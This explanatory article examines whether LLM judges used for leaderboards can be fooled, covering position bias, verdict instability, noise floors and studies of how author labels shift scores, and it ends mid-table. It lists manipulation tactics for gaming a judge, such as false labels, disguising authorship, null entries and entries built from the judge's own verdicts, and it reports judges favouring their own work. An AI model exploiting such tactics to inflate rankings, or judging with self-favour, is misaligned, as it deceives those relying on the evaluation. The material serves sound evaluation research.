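# Can Model Judges Be Fooled? Testing AI Rankings Against Mislabelled, Disguised and Copied Answers

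## How a model judge ranks answers and what counts as fooling it

A model judge is a language model that grades the answers of other language models. It reads a question and one or two answers, then returns a verdict. A program then turns many verdicts into a ranking. The *participants* in a ranking are the models that supply the answers, or the people who submit those models. Some have reason to want a higher place than their answers deserve because, according to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), consumers, investors and technology companies all treat a high place on a public leaderboard as a credible sign of quality.

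People use model judges because the alternatives are slow or do not work. A short program can grade a multiple-choice test against an answer key, but a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii has no key, and counting the words an answer shares with a sample answer is a poor measure of its quality. People can grade such a post, but they are expensive and hard to recruit in large numbers. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) gives this as the reason for the spread of model judges. It also cites critics who think the evidence does not justify the enthusiasm for them.

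The current practice dates to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the first systematic comparison of model judges with human graders. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, in eight categories from roleplay to coding, and collected six models' answers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged the answers, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human grader on 85% of comparisons, while two human graders agreed on 81%. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models, whose comparisons determine adjacent places in a ranking, to nearly 100% for pairs in which one model was much stronger.

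Later judges have stayed close to that 85%, and people disagree with one another too often on these questions for the figure to have risen much. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on the MT-Bench votes, including the strongest models of April 2026, and found raw agreement between 79% and 85%. They also computed Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance (0 is no better than chance, 1 is full agreement). The same judges scored only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance probably does not explain the whole drop, because the raw figure leaves out ties, and with two equally common outcomes 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.70. Even so, 85% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because some of it would occur by chance.

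### From two answers to a verdict

Zheng and colleagues give an example of how a judge reaches a verdict. Two models were asked how much a man paid for five books at $20 each, three at $30 and two at $45. The correct total is $280, but one model answered $115 and the other $295.

In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge is given a question and two answers, and picks the better answer or calls a tie. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to weigh helpfulness, accuracy, depth and a few other qualities, explain itself briefly, and finish with a letter for its choice. In one example, GPT-4 correctly calculated three subtotals of 100, 90 and 90, but added them up to 295 and chose the model that had answered $295. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same question without the two answers, it got the correct total of 280. The wrong answer in the prompt had apparently caused the judge's error.

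*Pointwise scoring* shows the judge a single answer and asks for a score, usually from 1 to 10, or for a pass or fail. It needs fewer readings than pairwise comparison because the judge reads each answer only once, however many participants there are. But it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the organiser changes the judge model. The two formats can also disagree. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers in both formats. The models kept naming winners in the pairwise format, although their own scores for the two answers differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10.

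A third format, *grading against a reference answer*, adds a solution to the prompt. In the bookshop example, the judge would see $280 next to the two answers and could mark both as wrong. Zheng and colleagues tried this on ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. That fell to 6 with an instruction to solve the problem first, and to 3 with a reference solution that GPT-4 had written beforehand. All three formats remain standard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches them with sample prompts that differ little from those of 2023.

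The order of the two answers strongly affected the judges' verdicts. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced two very similar answers, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and an early Claude model in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first, although the prompt had told the judge to disregard order. To correct for this, the researchers run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times, recording a tie if the results are split.

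The 2023 paper listed two other faults besides this position bias and the weak grading of mathematics. One was verbosity bias, a preference for long answers, which the researchers tested by padding lists with reworded copies of items already in them. The other was self-preference, in which a judge favours its own answers more than their quality warrants, but the researchers had too little data to tell whether this occurred. Some of this has changed. In all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues examined, the correlation between extra length and winning was about 0.01 or less, though this was for ordinary answers, not deliberately padded ones. Position bias now varies greatly from judge to judge. Measured as how far one position's share of wins is from one half, it was 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba.

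### From many verdicts to a ranking

The simplest summary of many verdicts is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons that a participant wins. Suppose a participant meets one opponent on 80 questions, wins 50, ties 10 and loses 20. If a tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 55/80, or 69%.

Win rates rank participants fairly when they all face the same opponents. They mislead when one participant has faced mostly weak opponents and another mostly strong ones, which easily happens when there are too many pairs to judge them all. Judging every pair of m participants on n questions takes nm(m − 1)/2 comparisons. With 80 questions, that is 1,200 comparisons for 6 participants and 34,800 for 30. Judging each pair again with the answers in the opposite order doubles these totals.

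The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have applied to sports results and taste tests since the 1950s, allows for the strength of the opposition. It gives every participant i a strength θi and assumes that participant i beats participant j with probability

p = 1/(1+e^(θj−θi))

where e is about 2.718. Two equally strong participants each win half the time, since e^0 is 1. If i is stronger by 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 1/(1 + 0.368), so a gap of 1 means winning about 73% of comparisons. A gap of 2 means about 88%. To get the scores, a program works backwards from the recorded verdicts and looks for the strengths that make those verdicts most probable. Only the gaps carry meaning, because adding the same number to every strength leaves all the probabilities as they were. The common scale also lets the model compare participants that never met. If A is 1 above B and B is 1 above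 C, then A should beat C 88% of the time.

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, compared Bradley–Terry scores with win rates and two other methods and found that Bradley–Terry rankings came closest, on average, to rankings by correct answers. The advantage depends on missing data. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment by Liusie and colleagues in which Bradley–Terry and win rates performed almost identically when every pair had a verdict, and Bradley–Terry did slightly better when only some pairs did.

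Gaps in strength on a real leaderboard can be narrow. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* reports that in early 2026 the top-ranked model there won only 58% of its comparisons with the 20th. By the formula above, that is a gap of 0.32. A trick that raised the 20th model's strength by a third of a point would have brought it level with the first.

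To check a judge's ranking against another ranking, one needs a measure of agreement, and the usual one is *Kendall's tau*. It goes through every pair of participants and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D). Then

τ = (C − D)/(C + D)

Suppose people rank five models V, W, X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the judge ranks them V, X, W, Y, Z. Five models make ten pairs. The two rankings agree on nine pairs and reverse one, W and X, so tau (τ) is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Identical rankings score 1, fully reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings tend towards 0. The share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2, which is 10% here.

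Tau does not depend on where in the ranking a reversal occurs. If the judge had ranked the models W, V, X, Y, Z, tau would again be 0.8, but the winner would be different. A test for whether one participant has cheated its way up should therefore report the change in that participant's rank alongside tau.

### Two ways to be fooled

In the simplest sense, a judge is fooled on a single verdict if that verdict changes when only something irrelevant to the quality of the answers has changed. To test this, the experimenter has the judge compare two answers, alters the author's name or the layout, and runs the comparison again. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reports the result as a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the alteration. The test needs no human graders or answer key, but the experimenter must decide what is irrelevant, which can be contentious. A longer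 answer, for example, may be padded or may be more complete.

Showing that a judge was fooled also requires a baseline, because its verdicts can vary even when the answers stay the same. Yagubyan gave the judge each pair of answers 50 times, changing only their order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same pair, and on the worst question 56% did. The pairs were deliberately close, so verdicts on easier comparisons should vary less. Still, if a judge changes 14% of its verdicts after a change of name, the name may not be the cause.

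In the other sense, a judge is fooled if it ranks a participant higher than a *trusted standard* does, meaning human judgments or known correct answers. Remeli and Hardt took five benchmarks with answer keys, hid the keys from the judge, and compared the judge's Bradley–Terry ranking with the ranking by accuracy. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as judge, the two rankings disagreed on 6 to 9% of the pairs of models on four benchmarks. They disagreed on 20% on the fifth, where gpt-oss-20b was less accurate than any model it was ranking.

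Comparisons with human votes gave much less consistent results. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges from three companies decide 4,000 Arena comparisons among nine systems, on which visitors had already voted. Tau with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Of the 36 pairs of systems, the two judges closest to the human ranking each reversed two, and the judge furthest from it reversed fifteen. Some of the disagreement may come from the human votes, since only one visitor voted on each comparison. Han and Kim also caution that agreeing more with Arena voters does not make a judge more correct.

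The results of that experiment did not depend on any participant trying to cheat. A participant can rank too high simply because the judge makes mistakes, so a poor tau does not prove manipulation. To attribute a high rank to a trick, one has to enter the same participant with and without the trick and compare the two ranks.

A judge can be fooled on individual verdicts and still rank the participants correctly. For example, if it favours long answers but all participants write at similar length, the order may not change. A ranking can also be wrong when the verdicts are consistent. A judge that accepted $295 for the bookshop question every time, whatever the names or layout, would pass any test that looks for changed verdicts and still reward the wrong participant.

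### What a participant can try

Six manipulations are worth testing. A *false label* gives the judge the wrong author for an answer. *Rewording* changes an answer's phrasing to hide who wrote it. A *null entry*, such as one fixed text sent in reply to every question, does not address what was asked. *Copied work* is someone else's answer submitted as one's own. An entry *built with the judge* uses verdicts from the judge that will grade it, or from a similar judge, to produce its answers. *Clones* are extra entries of the same or nearly the same model under other names.

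Mislabelling and rewording require a participant to control different things. To use a false label, a participant must control something the judge will read as a statement of authorship, and blind judging removes the obvious place for it by hiding the names. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the researchers controlled the label themselves, changing only the words that told the judge whether the work was its own or another model's. To reword an answer, a participant needs control over its text but no access to the judge's inner workings. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing just two words with synonyms made judges noticeably worse at recognising their own answers.

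For null entries, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) assumed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that the cheat can send queries to the judge but can't see the test questions or the judge's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. A copier needs another participant's answers, or a stronger model to which it can quietly forward the questions. To build an entry using the judge, a participant must know which model will judge, or make a good guess at a similar one, and have enough access to collect that model's verdicts in advance. Submitting clones requires no knowledge of the judge, only an organiser who accepts several entries from the same source.

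## Testing the judge on identical, empty and repeated answers

Before testing any manipulation, an experimenter needs baseline measurements of how often the judge changes its verdict on the same answers and how often it picks a winner when neither answer is better. *Control pairs*, which are pairs of answers whose right verdict the experimenter already knows, help to provide these baselines. The checks in this section need few or no human graders, so the experimenter can easily run them first.

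The simplest control asks the judge to compare an answer with an exact copy of itself. The judge should call a tie, because any reason for preferring one copy applies equally to the other. Given two empty answers, it should either call a tie or decline to choose. Both controls need a prompt that allows ties, since otherwise the judge has to pick a winner.

Two more controls use ordinary pairs of different answers. In the first, the judge sees the same pair in both orders and should either pick the same answer both times or call a tie both times. In the second, the experimenter repeats exactly the same call and should get the same verdict. Neither control requires the experimenter to know which answer is better.

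The last two controls alter one answer. One reverses its meaning, so that a correct statement becomes false, and the verdict should change. The other changes only its layout, say by adding blank lines, and the verdict should stay the same. The reversal is essential because a judge that called every pair a tie would pass the other five controls.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) add a check across three or more answers. Their test suite, Sage, has 650 questions and measures whether a judge's preferences are stable and transitive, meaning that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If a judge's preferences are not transitive, they cannot all fit into one consistent ranking.

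### Identical and empty answers

A light detector's dark current is the small current it produces in complete darkness. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, use the term for a judge's tendency to name a winner when there is nothing to judge. They tested three open models: Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, and Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B from Alibaba. Each model compared pairs of exact duplicates in 120 calls, 40 with empty answers, 40 with only whitespace and 40 with identical text. The prompt told the judge that the answers might be equally good and allowed a tie.

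Neither Qwen model named a winner in any of the 120 calls. Llama named a winner in 80, a dark current of 67%. All 80 calls compared empty or whitespace pairs, and Llama named no winner in the 40 calls with identical text. The 67% therefore describes how Llama handles blank answers, which matters if participants might submit them but has little bearing on a ranking of ordinary answers.

A second experiment used answers that were equally good but not identical. For each of ten tasks, the researchers wrote a checklist of required elements and produced answers of similar length that covered the same elements in different words. This gave 60 pairs, all ties by the checklist, and each pair was judged in both orders.

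| Judge | Winner named, blank pairs (80 calls) | Winner named, identical texts (40 calls) | Winner named, same content reworded (120 calls) | Same position won in both orders (60 pairs) | Same answer won in both orders (60 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 | 0 | 120 | 58 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 0 | 119 | 32 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 0 | 31 | 5 | 0 |

Passing the identical-text control was almost no guide to how a judge would handle the reworded pairs, because a judge can notice that two texts are the same without being good at recognising equal quality. Llama and the smaller Qwen named a winner nearly every time the wording differed, and Llama's choice depended almost entirely on the order of the answers.

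The 27 pairs in which Qwen2.5-14B chose the same answer in both orders are harder to interpret. One phrasing may have been clearer than the other, and Usami and colleagues acknowledge that people might notice such differences too. They count these choices as false preferences only because their task defines quality by the checklist. Clearer phrasing can't explain the 32 pairs in which the winner changed with the order.

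The researchers also tried a stricter prompt on Qwen2.5-32B, telling it to call a tie whenever the answers differed only in wording, style, fluency or length. With this prompt, the model named no winner in any of the 120 calls on reworded pairs, but it also missed some real differences. They did not run the prompt on the blank and identical pairs, so it is unknown how often the model would still name a winner on those.

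### The same call again

Yagubyan measures instability with a *flip rate*, the share of repeated calls that depart from the most common verdict. If N calls on one pair give nA verdicts for answer A, nB for answer B and ntie ties, then

FR = 1 − max(nA, nB, ntie)/N

Suppose a judge makes ten calls and picks A six times, B three times and a tie once. The flip rate is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. With three possible verdicts, the highest possible flip rate is two thirds, which occurs when the verdicts split evenly.

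Flip rates in that study varied widely between questions around the 13.6% average. Half the questions had flip rates of no more than 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, the two OpenAI judges. But each judge's flip rate exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 questions. Verdicts were least stable on coding, writing and reasoning questions, and rarely changed on factual knowledge. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also found low agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, in tasks that included scoring summaries and comparing conversations.

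Temperature controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words. Setting it to zero cut the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, and one question still had a rate of 50%. Yagubyan suspects that the remaining flips come from small numerical variations in how OpenAI's servers process each request. A simpler explanation may be position bias. The order of the answers varied between calls, so a judge that always picked the first one would have a flip rate of about 50% without any randomness in its choices. The flip rate in this study therefore mixes random variation with position bias.

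An experimenter can separate random variation from position bias by repeating calls with the answers in a fixed order, then swapping the order and repeating them again. *Judging the Judges*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, measures the two separately in a study of 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. It reports whether a judge repeats its verdict, whether the verdict stays the same when the answers are swapped, and which position the judge favours when the verdict changes.

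Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A, described as the first one shown, on 21 of the 29 questions. But GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A and GPT-4o every answer B. Yagubyan acknowledges that the result may partly reflect a preference for its own answers.

Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases (two judges on ten of the questions). A flip rate measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

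### Reversed meanings and changed layouts

*Judge Reliability Harness* presents a software library from the RAND Corporation that automates several of these controls in four stages. First, the library loads a set of graded answers and converts them to a common format. Second, language models write altered versions and check that each has the intended effect, and a person can edit or reject them. Third, the judge grades the resulting versions. Fourth, the library calculates how often the judge's grades match the expected ones.

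The alterations include reversing an answer's meaning, paraphrasing it, and making it longer or shorter. Three others change only the layout: blank lines between paragraphs, extra spaces within lines, and indentation. The library also sends unchanged answers to the judge repeatedly. The RAND researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, with about ten items per test. On two of the benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judge makes a yes-or-no decision about harmful content. On a third, Persuade, it scores school essays from 1 to 6.

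On average, the judges gave the expected decision for only 50% of the answers with reversed meanings on FORTRESS and 63% on HarmBench. The test may explain some of these failures, because GPT-4o mini wrote the reversed answers, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests may fail to write a properly harmful answer. The researchers had this problem with a fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, which uses records of AI agents carrying out tasks. They had to correct 14 of the 16 records into which GPT-4o was supposed to insert violations. On FORTRESS and HarmBench, they accepted the altered answers without edits.

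The corrected AgentHarm records are probably the better evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet on this benchmark, missed 5 of the 16 violations, and the other three judges missed 2 each. Gemini reported violations in 4 of 16 records that had none, while the others did so in 1 each.

The paper concludes that layout changes affect judges more than paraphrasing does. On the essays, the judges gave the expected score in 35%, 53% and 40% of cases after the three layout changes, and in 60% after a paraphrase. But they gave it in only 38% of cases when the essays were repeated unchanged, so most of the apparent layout effect on this benchmark could be ordinary grading error. The average errors, in points on the six-point scale, allow a comparison of individual judges. The columns here assume that the paper numbers its layout tests in the order it describes them.

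| Judge | Unchanged, repeated | Blank lines | Extra spaces | Indentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Blank lines seem to have affected Claude and Gemini, whose errors rose by 0.8 and 0.9 points. Llama's error did not rise under any of these changes. Errors were generally smaller with extra spaces and indentation than with no change, which is hard to explain except by chance. With ten essays per test, chance could account for much of the table.

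A different paper called *Judging the Judges*, by Soumik, gives better evidence that layout matters. It tested five judges from four companies and found style biases from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of markdown formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type) over plain prose. Position bias was at most 0.04. But markdown is a bigger change than a few blank lines, and it can make an answer easier to read, so an experimenter who wants a control with an undisputed right verdict should change only the spacing.

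### Setting the noise floor

The *noise floor* is the rate of wrong or changed verdicts without any manipulation, and later test results have to exceed it. The controls give one floor for false winners and another for changed verdicts.

For false winners, the number of calls limits how low a floor the experimenter can claim. If a judge names no winner in n identical pairs, the true rate could still be as high as

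1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95% confidence, or roughly 3/n. Llama's clean record on 40 identical texts is thus compatible with a false-winner rate of up to 7%. In a later experiment, Usami and colleagues used 102 questions, for which a clean record brings the limit down to 2.9%. Two false winners among the 102 would raise it to 6.0%. Getting the limit down to 1% takes 299 clean calls. These should be on different questions, because repeating one question mostly tests the same verdict again.

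Changed verdicts need a different calculation. The flip rate compares each call with the majority, whereas a test of, say, a false name usually compares one call before the change with one call after it. If the judge picks A, B and a tie with probabilities pA, pB and ptie, two separate calls disagree with probability

1 − (pA² + pB² + ptie²)

For the 6–3–1 split above, this is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54, which is higher than the flip rate of 0.4. An experimenter who used the flip rate as the floor would mistake some noise for an effect.

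Measuring this floor directly is easier. The experimenter runs the judge on each pair three times, twice unchanged and once with the manipulation, keeping the answers in the same order. The floor is the share of verdicts that differ between the two unchanged calls, and the manipulation has to change a larger share. With 200 pairs and a floor of 20%, the excess must be about 8 percentage points to stand out from chance. Detecting an excess of 5 points takes about 500 pairs, which means 1,500 calls, or 3,000 if every comparison runs in both orders.

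Counting the changed verdicts can miss an effect that shows up in their direction. Suppose 40 of 200 verdicts change when an answer is given a false name, which is the 20% expected from noise. Noise alone should move about 20 towards the renamed answer and 20 away from it. If 30 move towards it and 10 away, the name has probably had an effect, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time.

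Calling the judge several times and taking the majority vote can reduce the noise. In Yagubyan's data, a single call matched the majority of 50 calls 87% of the time. Three calls raised this to 90% and eleven to 95%, but on the less stable half of the questions even 50 calls did not reach 95%. The paper recommends at least 10 calls per question, 20 for published results and 50 for leaderboards. For a ranking, using the same number of calls to cover more questions will usually help more, because it also averages out differences between questions. Neither approach removes a consistent bias, since a judge that favours the first position will do so in every call.

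The floor applies only to the model and prompt used to measure it. Usami and colleagues gave 32 pairs of programs that behaved identically to Qwen3.8, which correctly called a tie every time. When the prompt also showed a third, faulty program that was not allowed to win, the share of correct ties fell to 86%. Adding the third program did not affect a gpt-oss model from OpenAI.

Replies that the ranking program can't read need to be counted separately. In another run by the same researchers, the program rejected 211 of 612 replies from the model Devstral Small 2 because the model had wrapped them in formatting marks. The researchers set the whole run aside. If they had counted those replies as ties, the judge would have appeared less prone to picking false winners than the evidence supported.

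### A judge that hardly distinguishes between answers

A judge that gives every answer 9 out of 10 has an excellent noise floor but is useless for ranking. It ties identical answers, repeats its scores exactly, and is unaffected by layout or false names. Checking its agreement with human graders may not expose the problem. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* gives the example of a test set in which 90% of items deserve a pass. A judge that passes everything is 90% accurate on that set but catches none of the failures.

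Google's audit guidance of October 2026, reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), addresses the same weakness and has three parts. The first is to score the same output several times and measure the variation, since a large variation suggests that the grading instructions are too vague. Used alone, this check would favour the judge that always answers 9, because its scores never vary. The second is to compare the judge with human experts using a chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa, which would give the judge that passes everything a score of zero. The third is to use several judges, either with one criterion each or with at least two different models grading the same output.

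The 102-question experiment by Usami and colleagues includes a control that a judge can't pass by calling everything a tie. For each question, the judge compares a good answer with its exact copy, and then with a worse answer of similar length, in both orders. To pass, it has to call the first comparison a tie often enough and pick the better answer in the second often enough.

If a judge fails in this way, the organiser can try pairwise comparison instead of scores, or rewrite the scoring instructions so that each grade has a distinct meaning. In Yagubyan's study the scores clustered near the top of the scale, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 for the two sets of answers, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points on a single score. Those answers were all good by design, so the clustering may have been correct. The organiser can check by adding answers that are plainly wrong. If they also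 score 9, the organiser needs another judge, because a judge that scores everything highly would appear immune to every manipulation.

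## Testing whether the name on an answer changes the verdict

To test the effect of a false label, the experimenter changes only what the judge reads about an answer's author. The judge grades the answer in separate calls with no author stated, with the true author and with a false one. The experimenter repeats the call with no author stated to measure how much the grade varies when nothing has changed.

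The false labels matter because true ones can't show what the judge is reacting to. With only true labels, every answer labelled as the judge's own really is its own, so a higher score might come from the label, from a writing style the judge likes, or from better work. Crossing the stated author with the real one separates the label from the rest. If S(real, stated) is the average score for each combination, the two effects are

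label effect = ½ [S(own, own) − S(own, other) + S(other, own) − S(other, other)]

author effect = ½ [S(own, own) − S(other, own) + S(own, other) − S(other, other)]

To measure the label effect, an experimenter shows a judge the same answers under different labels. Measuring the author effect means comparing different answers under the same label, so the result mixes the judge's preference for its own work with real differences in quality unless the experimenter has matched the answers.

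### "Your own" against "another language model"

Chae and colleagues ran this design on ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To keep writing style out of the experiment, they had the judges grade selections of story ingredients instead of prose. Each model chose the 20 ingredients it considered most useful for a single story from a pool of 200 one-sentence events, characters, settings and styles, and did this 30 times. The models then graded the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence. The selections still differed enough by author that a simple classifier matched 51% of them to the right model, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

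The judges first rated the selections blind. For each judge, the researchers then found 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge itself and one by another model, that it had scored nearly equally. The judge rated each selection again, three times with a prompt that called it "your own selection" and three times with one that called it the work of "another language model". The prompts never named a model. This made 4,800 runs in total.

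| Real author | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 | 0.42 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 | 0.43 |

The label effect is about 0.43 points, whoever made the selection. The author effect is about 0.02 points, but the researchers had picked pairs with equal blind scores, so it was bound to be close to zero. The blind round tests whether judges favour their own selections when these are unlabelled. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, though the other judges often liked those selections too. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that barely varied their scores, the researchers estimated a self-preference of 0.003 points. With all ten judges included, the estimate was 0.18 points, and its margin of error included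 zero once the researchers allowed the effect to differ between judges.

All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were labelled as another model's, by 0.19 points for Llama 4 Maverick and up to 0.65 for Qwen3.6-35B. Compared with their blind scores, six judges both raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered scores for those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the others', so an experiment that compared the "own" label with no label would have missed GPT-5.5's bias.

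One objection is that a list of 20 story ingredients has no correct score, so a label could sway judges that were close to guessing. The results give this some support. The label shifted originality scores by 0.53 points, but it shifted coherence scores by only 0.29, and a judge can partly check coherence by looking for contradictions.

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a scale of 1 to 10, or about 2% of the scale, compared with 7% for the story selections. It raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so the label does not simply make a judge score everything higher.

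In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated the harmfulness of stories written in response to moral dilemmas from Reddit. Their ratings shifted more when the prompt attributed a story to the judge itself than when it attributed the story to another model.

### Real names bring a reputation with them

If a leaderboard showed its judge labels, they would probably be model names rather than the words "your own". *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) tested how real model names affect judging. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. All three then judged the posts with no names, with true names, and with the names rotated in two different ways. They voted for the best post on each title and scored every post for coherence,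 informativeness and conciseness.

False names changed the votes by up to 50 percentage points and the scores by up to 12. The table shows the share of votes that each judge gave to its own posts.

| Judge | No name | True name | False name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50% | 45% | 26% as Gemini |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 11% | 51% as Claude |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 60% | 54% as ChatGPT, 18% as Gemini |

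Only Claude voted for its own posts most often under their true name, so the judges were not simply favouring their own names. The paper says that in one of the rotations the judges consistently preferred posts they believed to be their own, but Gemini's votes contradict this. It voted for its own posts far more often when they carried Claude's name. Claude's name generally helped a post and Gemini's hurt it, whichever model was judging.

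A real name therefore has two possible effects on a judge. If R is the reputation of the named model and F is the judge's favour towards itself, then

shift = R for another model's name, and R + F for the judge's own name.

Claude gave its own posts 13 more points of the vote when its name was shown. ChatGPT, which was not judging its own work, gave Claude's posts 11 more points when Claude's name was shown. If Claude's reputation affects both judges equally, self-favour accounts for only about 2 of Claude's 13 points. These figures are rough, because the paper reports no margins of error and a single title accounts for 10 points of the vote.

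Judges may differ, however, in which model names they favor. In a code-review test, an experimenter gave three open models identical Python code and changed only a tag naming the coding agent that had supposedly submitted it. Each model had to choose between merging the code and testing it first. Qwen3.6-27B was 19 percentage points more likely to merge code tagged "Claude Opus 4.6" than untagged code, and it favored names from its own family less than those of other models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b chose testing more often for code tagged with any name than for untagged code, though the increase was smallest for OpenAI's models.

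The same test included invented model names. One of them made Qwen about 8 points more likely to merge, so nearly half of the apparent Claude effect may be a reaction to seeing any name. To measure the effect of reputation, an experimenter should compare a real name with both an invented name and no name.

### A medical test in which names hardly mattered

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found strong self-preference that barely changed when the names became visible. They took 620 questions that practising US doctors had asked and had eight models answer them, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. The same eight models then judged, each ranking all eight answers to a question from best to worst with no ties. For every answer, the researchers calculated

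D = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

A rank of 1 is best, so a positive D means a judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Since all the judges rank the same text, a model does not get a high D merely by writing good answers.

With names hidden, D averaged 1.22 places and was positive for all eight judges, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers then repeated the judging on 200 of the questions with every answer correctly labelled. On those questions, showing the names reduced self-preference by about 8%, from a D of 1.24 places to 1.15 (a change of −0.094, 95% confidence interval −0.148 to −0.040).

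The names could still have affected the rankings. If a model places its own answer third and the other judges place it fourth on average, D is 1. If the model has a good reputation and every judge moves the answer up one place on seeing its name, D is still 1. D cancels out any effect of reputation that the judges share, so it isolates self-favour well but is a poor test of whether names distort a ranking. An effect like the "Claude" effect that Saraf and colleagues found could be present in full and leave D almost unchanged.

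### Why the experiments disagree

Cancelling reputations explains much of the gap between the medical study and the blog-post study, but it can't explain the gap with the study by Chae and colleagues, which used no names.

Another possible reason is that some judges had little room to rank their own answers higher. Three of the medical judges already placed their own answers near the top when judging blind. Their average ranks, calculated from the share of competitors each ranked below itself, were 1.04 for Claude Opus 5, 1.44 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 1.74 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so showing their names could raise them by less than one place. The other five had more room, but their D changed by between −0.24 and +0.02.

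The medical study also used only true names. If a judge already favours its own answers because of how they read, correctly naming the author may add little to that preference. In the story experiment, the judge had no prose to compare and the two selections had equal blind scores, so only the label could lead it to prefer one.

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) helps to choose between these explanations because it used false model names on ordinary text and had the judges score one document at a time. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored 90 texts written by models from the same three companies, 12 times under each of eight file names. Some file names pointed to a model ("Document_from_Claude"), others to a person, and others to nobody. When a judge scored its own company's texts, they scored higher under that company's name than under the two rival names,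 by 0.02 points out of 10 for GPT, 0.02 for Claude and 0.16 for Gemini. Claude's 0.02 is within the margin of error.

When the file name gave no author, the judges' scores for their own companies' texts differed much more from what the other scores predicted: GPT's were 0.34 points higher, Gemini's 0.55 higher and Claude's 0.28 lower. So the text mattered more than the name, as in the medical study, even though the names Popov used were often false and his judges never ranked anything.

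| Study | What the judge read | False labels | Verdict | Effect of the label on self-favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
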